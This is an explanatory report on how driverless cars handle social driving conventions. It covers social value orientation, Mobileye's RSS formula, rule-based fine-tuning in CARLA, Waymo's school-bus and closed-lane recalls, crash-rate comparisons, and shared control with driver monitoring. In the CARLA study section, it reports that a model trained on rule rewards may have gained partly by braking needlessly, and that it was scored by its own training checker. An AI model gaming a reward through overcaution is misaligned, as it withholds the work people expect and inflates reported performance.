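Social value orientation is an angle that describes how a driver weighs their own reward against another person's. At 0° only the driver's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. Suppose that merging now gives the merging driver a reward of 4 for saving time and the driver behind a reward of −3 for having to brake, while waiting for the next gap gives them 1 and 2. A merging driver at 0° would merge now, and one at 45° would wait.

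| φ | Value of merging now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.0 | 1.0 | Merge |
| 20° | 2.7 | 1.6 | Merge |
| 31° | 1.9 | 1.9 | Either |
| 45° | 0.7 | 2.1 | Wait |
| 90° | −3.0 | 2.0 | Wait |

The two options are equal when 4cos(φ) − 3sin(φ) = cos(φ) + 2sin(φ), which gives tan(φ) = 0.6 and an angle of about 31°. A driver who merges here therefore probably has an angle below 31°, and one who waits probably has an angle above it. A single merge gives only a rough bound, so a car has to watch a driver for a while to narrow the estimate.

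Schwarting and colleagues' method estimates these angles for nearby human drivers, then uses game theory to predict each driver's best response to the others. The car plans its own path around those predictions, within safety limits. Including the angle reduced prediction error by 25 per cent. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that this result was validated on 92 merges by human drivers. The researchers also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane. The 25 per cent is an improvement in predicting human drivers, so it doesn't show that a car using the method would merge more smoothly in real traffic.

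The car also needs an angle of its own. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that an angle between the two extremes gives the best result for traffic as a whole. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) restricts the angle to between 0° and 90° so that the car will yield to a pedestrian when necessary. It also notes that the game-theory version is hard to use in practice because finding a set of moves that nobody would want to change alone takes long computations.

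*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so it isn't obvious whether the formula should count it under "own" or "other". Generosity also doesn't determine whose turn it is. Two considerate drivers at a four-way stop can keep waving each other on, and a higher angle makes the standoff last longer.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

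Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, took a different approach in 2017. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, turns the idea of careful driving into distances and responses that software can check. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

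Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time, during which it might still be accelerating at up to a. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

For two cars at 50 km/h, with a response time of half a second, a of 2, b_min of 4 and b_max of 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives a distance of about 23 metres. If engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to under 14 metres. The formula is exact, but choosing its inputs requires a judgement about what counts as reasonable driving, which is partly a matter of convention. Many people in dense traffic follow about one second behind, which is 14 metres at this speed, so if a car keeps a gap of 23 metres, another driver will often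 move into it.

RSS puts its principles as five rules of common sense:

- don't hit the car in front
- don't cut in recklessly
- right of way is given, not taken
- take care where visibility is limited
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one

The right-of-way rule requires a car with a green light to stop for someone running the red. At a four-way stop, a car should take its turn only if the others are letting it go. The visibility rule is relevant to the Santa Monica crash, in which a line of parked vehicles hid a child.

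RSS rules out dangerous actions and leaves the planner to choose among the rest. Two cars that both wait at a narrow gap satisfy every distance rule, but neither gets through. Estimating the other driver's preferences through social value orientation can help the planner choose, so the two methods can work together.

### Learning from human drivers and from written rules

Engineers can also train a model to learn conventions from recordings of human driving. A network trained on enough of a city's traffic will learn how people there merge and edge forward, without anyone having to describe either habit. It will also learn bad habits, because conventions and common faults both appear in the data as things drivers usually do. It learns little about rare situations, and nothing about a rule that the recorded drivers never follow.

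*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, November 2026) combined imitation with explicit rules. In the CARLA driving simulator, the researchers first trained a small vision-language-action model to copy an "expert", an automatic program that followed its route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. The trained model passed 92.9 per cent of all the rule checks, yet it failed to slow down every time it was supposed to give way to a pedestrian, and on icy roads it kept to a safe speed only 43.6 per cent of the time.

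The second stage of training used three parts of the Highway Code, covering safe speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users. For each image, a separate vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the road was wet or a pedestrian was waiting. A logic program then worked out which rules applied and how strict they should be. For speed, it took the lowest of four limits, based on road layout, other road users, weather and visibility.

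The driving model proposed four slightly different actions for each image, and a simple model of the car's motion projected where each would lead. Every applicable rule scored the result +1 if the action complied and −1 if it didn't. The total reward was

reward = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules satisfied − squared difference from the expert's action

Suppose two rules apply. An action that satisfies both scores 1.05, and an action that breaks one scores 0.025. If the action that satisfies both differs from the expert's throttle setting by 0.5, it loses 0.25 but still scores much higher than the action that breaks a rule. The rules can therefore override the expert's example, which isn't possible with plain imitation.

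The best version passed 97.6 per cent of checks, including every check on priority and on icy roads. Following distance hardly improved, with the pass rate rising from about 88 to about 90 per cent. Dagda and colleagues say this was difficult because the required gap constantly changes with other traffic.

Some of the gain may be due to caution. When driving straight, the best version braked in 38.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for the other two versions trained with the rules, and accelerated in only 4 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent. None of the three rules penalises needless slowness, and the reward has no term for completing the journey. The test was also lenient, because a car passes the priority check by starting to slow down, whether or not it stops in time. Dagda and colleagues used the same rule checker for training and scoring, so the results would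 not expose mistakes in the checker. The model predicted actions for about 3,600 recorded images and did not drive a car.

The work also shows how much interpretation a written rule needs. Much of the Highway Code is advice, and "adapt your speed to the conditions" doesn't specify a number. Researchers have to choose one, as Mobileye's engineers have to choose a braking rate.

### The school-bus recall

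In 2025, a courtesy built into Waymo's software led its driverless cars to break the law on stopping for school buses. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses, which is sensible when a bus is trying to pull out of a stop. But American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds back, because children may be crossing.

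In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The courtesy feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. After the change, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on past the flashing lights to clear the path.

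| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release with the new prediction method, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September 2025 | First known case, in which a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then drives on |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opens an investigation |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo decides to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release |
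| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Waymo linked 12 police citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and reported no collisions. NHTSA opened its investigation because of an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car came from a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm.

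In terms of social value orientation, the car considered the bus's interests but misjudged them. A higher angle would not have helped, because the more a car values another vehicle's progress, the more readily it moves out of the way. The fix instead ranked staying put for a school bus above clearing the way. The case also shows that engineers need to retest a courtesy whenever the prediction software changes, because the courtesy relies on that software's predictions of what others want.

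Most of the incidents that the regulator counted came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal. The Austin school district in Texas documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six. The courtesy feature can't explain all the later cases, because in January 2026 a remote worker gave one of the cars a wrong answer about a school bus. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the new query will cover the causes of the later incidents.

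Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is compatible with the regulator's count if most of the later incidents happened over the winter. It may also make the cars look better than they are, since schools close for the summer and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas Atlanta depends on people witnessing violations.

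Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus laws. Waymo has said its cars were already better than people. Settling the matter would require knowing how often the cars meet a stopped school bus, a number NHTSA requested in December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Koopman also reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours and that the company refused.

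Koopman suggests a further difficulty for systems that learn from data. A stop sign on a post means stop, then go when it is clear, but the same sign on the side of a school bus means stay until it folds away. A model that has seen far more signs on posts could stop correctly for a bus and then leave too soon. Koopman doesn't claim that this caused the incidents, and Waymo's report gives a different cause for the early ones, but it is reasonable to test for it in the later ones.

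### The traffic break on I-280

On the day the regulator opened its query, a driverless Waymo tried to get past a police roadblock near San Francisco. California Highway Patrol officers were clearing debris from northbound I-280 during a routine traffic break, in which patrol cars slow and hold the traffic behind them. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes the car approaching the stopped line, edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer swerved into the gap, and the car resumed waiting with the other traffic.

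Other accounts make the car look bolder. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes it speeding past traffic, coming dangerously close to a patrol car and putting on its turn signal. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California's motor vehicle regulator cited the incident when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways days later.

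Drivers learn little from the written rules about what to do in a traffic break. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to give way to police vehicles using a siren and red lights, and to pull over until they have passed. An officer running a traffic break isn't trying to pass anyone. The law also requires drivers to obey an officer's signals, but a driver first has to recognise that the patrol car's swerving is a signal.

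Most people manage this without having read about traffic breaks. They see police cars moving across several lanes, conclude that the officers are doing it on purpose, and guess that something lies ahead. Other drivers' behaviour is further evidence. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, describes how drivers can infer the presence of a pedestrian they can't see when neighbouring cars slow down and stop, in effect using other people as sensors. On I-280, a whole line of drivers had stopped with an open gap in front of them, which a person would find suspicious.

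The press accounts include no explanation from Waymo, so the cause is uncertain. Barmann asks whether the cars recognise police only when their lights are flashing. Alternatively, the software may have recognised the patrol cars but treated them as slow traffic with an opening beside them. A planner that scores openings, as the software in the rider-and-horse car does, would rate that gap highly because the score does not account for an officer wanting it empty.

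Engineers could write a rule for traffic breaks, but there will always be other manoeuvres that the rules don't cover. A more general remedy is to reward a car for doing what the traffic around it does. The same review describes how Landolfi and Dragan (2018) added a reward of this kind and had the car work out which vehicles to follow, in what respects and when. With enough weight on that reward, the Waymo would probably have stayed in line. However, a car rewarded this way will also speed when the traffic around it does.

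### Whether a car should break the rules that people break

Human drivers often break traffic laws. A reader commenting on Koopman's article estimated that almost everyone commits ten or more violations a day, from speeding to rolling through stop signs, and argued that this is the baseline automated cars are trying to improve on. But a car that follows every rule can be hard to share a road with. If other traffic is doing 70 mph in a 65 mph zone, drivers have to overtake a car that keeps to the limit, and overtaking carries some risk. People may also exploit a car that never breaks a rule, or lose patience and do something dangerous to get round it.

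However, driving faster makes it harder to stop in time, even when social convention favours it. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph and 70 metres from 70 mph. At the point where the slower car stops, the faster one is still moving at 26 mph. Over a ten-mile trip, the extra speed saves about 40 seconds. A car that keeps to the limit can usually stay in the slow lane, where others can pass it more easily.

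Responsibility also differs, because a company that lets its cars exceed the speed limit sets a policy for thousands of them at once, while a person who drifts over it makes an individual lapse. California's rules have reflected this since 1 July 2026. Maxwell reports that officers there can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation, and that the company must report it to the state within 72 hours. Koopman notes that a human driver with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence, and he proposes a points system for automated cars.

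Some violations serve the purpose of the road rules better than obedience would. Examples include crossing a solid line slowly and with a clear view to get round a broken-down lorry, pulling onto the verge to let an ambulance through, and driving round the fallen tree in the shared-control example. Speeding to match the traffic mostly serves convenience, so the case for copying it is much weaker.

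When developers write exceptions to traffic rules into a car's software, other people can judge those exceptions. One version of Tesla's driver-assistance software let cars roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The regulator objected, and in 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove the feature. A network trained on human driving might roll through the same stops without anyone programming it to, and the only way to find that behavior is to test for it.

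## What crash and incident records show

Video tests measure how well a model reads gestures or predicts crossings, but people who share the road with driverless cars care mainly about how often those cars hurt someone. Waymo's cars have driven enough miles with nobody at the wheel to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, and Waymo's rate is much lower. In 2026, Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times, and California's regulator barred them from the state's freeways.

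### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, usually in millions of miles. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and state mileage estimates, while those for robotaxis come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The NHTSA reports include many trivial crashes that police reports leave out, because companies must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, while police usually file a report only when the damage is substantial. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

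Analysts therefore compare only crashes serious enough to appear in both sets of records. Waymo's main thresholds are any injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and a serious injury or death.

Police still miss many human crashes above the lowest threshold. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so police know about roughly 68 in every 100. To correct for this, analysts scale up the police figure:

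estimated human rate = police-reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate for crashes that police miss, but it doesn't adjust the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes. If police miss some of those too, the comparison slightly favors human drivers.

The comparison also has to cover similar roads. Waymo calculates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the Phoenix streets where its cars work, and 6.71 in San Francisco. A national average would make a robotaxi look better in Phoenix and worse in San Francisco. Waymo uses crash data from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't match the time of day because the estimates of human mileage are annual averages.

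Comparisons of crash rates can also be misleading if they confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records its own cars' mileage and every crash they are in, so its rate counts crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police reported 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi's rate with the 1.9 figure would overstate its relative risk by more than 70 per cent.

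Finally, chance affects small crash counts. A fleet with a fixed level of risk will have more crashes in some years than others, so analysts report a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of long-run averages that fits what they observed. For a fleet with three serious crashes, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo's latest data cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

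| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if the true figure were nearly nine, the upper end of the interval, Waymo's rate would be about 85 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The count may rise a little, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" until it obtains the report. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

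The pedestrian results are the best real-world evidence of how safely these cars deal with people on foot. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, against 93 expected from human drivers. By Waymo's definitions, the Santa Monica crash should be one of the seven. Seven is a small number, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

A low crash count doesn't show that the cars are good at interpreting people's glances or waves, because braking quickly, keeping to speed limits and never driving drunk also prevent crashes. A car that understood no gestures but stopped for everyone near the kerb would also injure few pedestrians.

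Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is smallest for rear-end crashes. Its cars were in 88 that caused an injury, against 169 expected, a reduction of 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for crashes between vehicles at intersections. These 88 make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the total includes cases in which a human driver hit the Waymo from behind. Needless braking would add to rear-end crashes, so they are a useful place to look for harm from false alarms about pedestrians.

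### Checks and criticisms

Waymo's researchers have published their method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, that study found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. The latest figures, from nearly five times the distance, show reductions of 95 and 93 per cent, so the advantage hasn't shrunk as the fleet has grown. Waymo also publishes its mileage by area and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

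Insurance claims offer a partial cross-check because they don't depend on police reports. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 3.8 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles and found 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. When the comparison was limited to people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. Waymo collaborated on the research, so it is not fully independent.

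Some of Waymo's publicity is more confident than the data justify. In a September 2026 post, Waymo calls the evidence "unequivocal" and says at least 841 people avoided injuries. That number is the total expected for human drivers minus Waymo's own total, and it relies on the correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the figure is about 510. Waymo's injury rate would still be 74 per cent below the human rate, so the data support the conclusion that its cars crash less, but the number of people who avoided injury is much less certain.

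The results also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. That group is right for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace typical traffic, but it sets a lower bar than the careful and competent driver whom Koopman would use. Waymo says a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

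These results apply only to Waymo. Calculating a comparable rate for Tesla's robotaxis, or for an operator in China, would require crash reports sorted by injury, driverless mileage for each city and human crash rates on the same streets. NHTSA's order requires every operator of automated vehicles in the US to report crashes, but crash counts alone can't give a rate, and Waymo shares its mileage data voluntarily. In China, where the order doesn't apply, a comparison would depend on what companies and local authorities release. Analysts would also have to exclude miles driven with a safety employee in the car, since that person may have prevented crashes.

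### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Its cars started entering closed lanes the following spring.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same in Phoenix |
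| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo changes the software again |
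| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo stops freeway driving across the US |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles |

The events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and updated on 2 July. Newspapers dated the recall to 17 June, the date on an earlier version, but NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a report from Waymo dated 12 June. The dates for the second recall, 26E086, come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which quotes the filing.

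Road workers use cones and closure signs to instruct drivers without having to stand there. In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise these instructions. In the Bay Area, Waymo says, they failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If a car moved through the cones to avoid something in its own lane, the fault resembles the one behind the school-bus recall, in which a sensible priority overrode a more important one.

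The June update was meant to fix both problems. It improved the recognition of work zones, ranked them above other hazards and made a car slow down when it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures. Cars still entered closures eight times in the autumn, and the three entries on 9 November came only days after the next update. It's unknown whether the June update made entries less frequent, because Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars passed correctly before and after it.

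None of the events in either recall caused a collision or an injury, but California's motor vehicle department acted because of the risk. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told reporters that the operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept driving into zones where people were working, Rivers reports. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

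Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which was more than the order required. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as its second freeway halt in California in a year. Keeping the cars off freeways is also the interim remedy for the second recall. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when Claims Journal published *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) on 23 November.

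### Why a low crash rate can hide a rare failure

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with its record in closed lanes, partly because the safety data cover only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so even a serious crash in a closed freeway lane would not have changed the published rate. Crash counts also leave out cars that enter a work zone on any road without hitting anyone.

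Rare situations would have little effect on the rate even if the data included every road. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets an officer or road worker directing traffic once every 5,000 miles. Over 271 million miles, that makes about 54,000 encounters. If the cars got 1 in 100 of them wrong, there would be about 540 failures, and if 1 failure in 50 injured somebody, there would be about 11 injury crashes. Those crashes would account for 0.04 of Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles. If the cars failed twice as often, the rate would rise to 0.71, and the reduction Waymo reports would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent.

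Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so much lower than human drivers' unless its cars could handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. This argument is good for everyday challenges, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but weak for a police traffic break, which most of its cars will rarely encounter.

Such failures by Waymo cars may add little to the total number of people hurt, and a city that refused robotaxis because they sometimes drive into closed lanes might end up with more injuries. But the injury rate averages the risk over everyone, while a car in a closed lane endangers the few people working there, who rely on drivers obeying the cones. A car that ignores an officer may also hold up an ambulance or block a fire crew, and neither would appear in a crash rate.

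People also drive into work zones by mistake. Without a rate for human drivers, the closed-lane record can't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at obeying cones. But the entries were frequent enough for the company to recall its software twice, and seven of its cars made the same kind of mistake on 18 May alone.

### How many encounters would be enough

Measuring skill in these situations requires a rate per encounter instead of per mile. Waymo's published data don't show how often its cars met an officer, a road worker with a sign or a closed lane. NHTSA asked for a similar number when it investigated the school-bus violations.

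Even with such a count, a clean record takes a long time to become convincing. If a car fails in a share p of its encounters, and each encounter is independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters is

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A car that failed at exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 encounters without a failure, but only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,000.

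At the illustrative rate of one encounter every 5,000 miles, 30,000 encounters would take 150 million miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles to its total between the end of March and the end of June, so at that pace it would need about nine months. If the encounters were ten times rarer, it would need more than seven years.

The real requirement is higher for two reasons. New software can introduce new failures, as the school-bus recall showed, so a clean record from before an update is only partial evidence about current cars. The encounters also aren't independent, because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred cars passing one closure correctly provide much less evidence than one car passing a hundred different closures.

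A company can gather evidence faster by staging encounters on a test track or in simulation, but these tests will include only the situations its engineers think of. Waymo could also count real encounters in its cars' recordings. It would have to search the video without relying on the driving software, because the car's log would not include an officer the car failed to notice.

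## Sharing control with a driver in the car

A person in the driving seat could catch rare failures that crash rates don't reflect, such as a car steering between cones into a closed lane. Whether that works depends on how the person and the car divide the driving. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021), a paper on unmanned aircraft, lists three ways to divide control, which exist in cars as supervision, handover and blending.

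### Supervision, handover and blending

In supervision, the machine drives while the human watches. Most driver assistance on sale works this way. The driver has to follow the traffic, compare what the car is doing with what it should be doing, and decide whether to wait or step in. Braking or turning the wheel switches the system off or overrides it. Often there is no alarm, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

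In a handover, the car drives until it reaches a limit, such as the end of the motorway, and then issues a takeover request. It keeps driving for a set period, called the time budget, while the driver puts down a phone, looks at the road and takes the wheel. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself. The driver doesn't have to watch the road constantly, but the car has to recognise its own limits. If it doesn't detect that it has entered a closed lane, for example, it won't issue a request.

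In blending, both steer at once and the car carries out a weighted average:

command = λ × human + (1 − λ) × machine

Here λ is the human's share of control, between 0 and 1. Suppose a crate lies in the middle of the lane, and the centre of the car must pass more than 1.6 metres to one side to clear it. The driver aims 2 metres to the left and the machine 2 metres to the right. If positions to the right are positive, the car heads for

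λ × (−2) + (1 − λ) × 2 = 2 − 4λ

| Human's share λ | Where the car passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 m to the right | Clears the crate |
| 0.25 | 1.0 m to the right | Hits it |
| 0.5 | Dead centre | Hits it |
| 0.75 | 1.0 m to the left | Hits it |
| 1 | 2.0 m to the left | Clears the crate |

Any λ from 0.1 to 0.9 causes a collision, although either driver alone would have missed the crate. When the two disagree about the direction, the system has to follow one driver by moving λ close to 0 or 1.

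*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) describes a system that yields control when the driver steers firmly and steers round obstacles itself when the driver's input is weak. In *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020), a motor in the steering wheel varies its impedance, roughly how hard it resists the driver's hands. The driver can feel which way the machine is steering and either push through the resistance or give way.

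*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) studies cars in which the driver's steering passes through a computer before it reaches the tyres. The software monitors the driver's recent steering and adjusts the weight given to the driver and the machine when their goals seem to differ. In simulation, giving the machine more authority reduced the driver's effort and improved path-following. But when the driver wanted to avoid an obstacle and the machine was not set to avoid it, the driver had to steer harder if the machine had more authority. The simulated driver was a mathematical model, so the result is weak evidence of how a startled person would behave.

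Firm steering is also weak evidence that the driver is right, because people steer firmly when they panic. A gradual change in λ passes through all the values that steer the car into the crate. At 50 km/h, a car 28 metres from the crate reaches it in two seconds, so if the system takes one second to shift control, the car covers half that distance on a bad course.

### Air-Guardian

MIT's Air-Guardian, an aircraft system from 2023, decides whether the pilot or a neural network should have control by comparing what each is attending to. An eye tracker records the pilot's gaze, and an algorithm called VisualBackProp produces a "saliency map" of the parts of the camera image that most influence the network's output. The pilot flies while the two attend to the same things, but the network takes over if the pilot is distracted or misses something, and can do so before the aircraft breaches any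 safety limit.

Yin, Chahine and colleagues tested their system with a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a small real drone. The pilot and the network used the same images to navigate to a target. MIT reports that the guardian lowered the risk of the flights and raised the success rate, but gives no figures and no comparison with the network flying alone. Pilots wanted an indicator, such as a bar on the screen, to show when the guardian had taken control, which points to a problem with mode awareness.

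MIT mentions cars only as a possible future use, and there has been no well-known test of the method in a car since then. Town driving would be a hard setting for it because drivers constantly look at mirrors, signs and people on the pavement, so their gaze would often differ from the network's attention for good reasons. For example, a driver might be looking at an officer whom the network hasn't detected. A simple rule that treats a mismatch as distraction would then take control away from the driver, even though the human is supposed to catch what the network misses.

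### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers use a simpler form of monitoring that checks whether the driver is watching the road. Since July 2026, EU rules have required a distraction warning in every newly registered car. A cabin camera can track gaze, eyelid closure and head position, and posture shows whether a driver is turned towards the back seat or has a hand near the wheel. Steering can also reveal impairment, but Greer and colleagues note that it varies with the road, traffic and driving style. None of these signs can show whether a driver looking straight ahead is thinking about the road.

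Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its request for exemptions from European rules, describes how the company's supervised driving system monitors the driver through a cabin camera and the force on the steering wheel. Warnings escalate if the driver stops paying attention. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car displays "Take Over Immediately" and slows to a stop.

Tesla wants permission to stop asking for hands on the wheel when the camera can see the driver. It also wants the car to be able to start manoeuvres, such as lane changes, even after a distraction warning. In support, Tesla reports that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver monitor, but that is still about 13 million. The figure also relies on what the monitor detects, so a driver whose daydreaming it missed would count as attentive.

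Greer and colleagues (2026) are studying speech as a further sign of impairment. Eighteen licensed drivers read set phrases, such as short commands to a car, first sober and then about 30 minutes after a drink measured to bring them to the US legal limit for driving. A model then had to classify each recording as sober or over the limit. Unlike steering, speech might reveal a problem before the car moves. But every participant gave the sober recording first, so a model could partly be detecting practice or tiredness. The researchers tried to limit this by having people read the phrases aloud once beforehand. They describe the method as a proxy for impairment to use alongside other signs, not a definitive test for alcohol.

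### Loss of attention and mode confusion

Driver monitoring is necessary because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them. *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) describes a trial in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, lent cars to 20 drivers. Ten of them had a Volvo that could both steer and control its speed. After a month, these ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start. The sample is small and covers one model of car, but the study is informative because it followed the same drivers as they got used to the system.

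Even an attentive driver can be wrong about what the car is doing, a failure called mode confusion. In an IIHS survey of about 2,000 people, *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020), 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". The share was a third or less for each of the other four names. Respondents weren't necessarily users of these systems, so the result shows how people interpret the name, not what owners do.

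Overriding only part of a system can also confuse the driver. With many driver-assistance systems, pressing the accelerator stops the car from braking for obstacles while the steering assistance stays on. A driver who feels the car keeping to its lane may assume that it will still brake for obstacles.

### Takeover time

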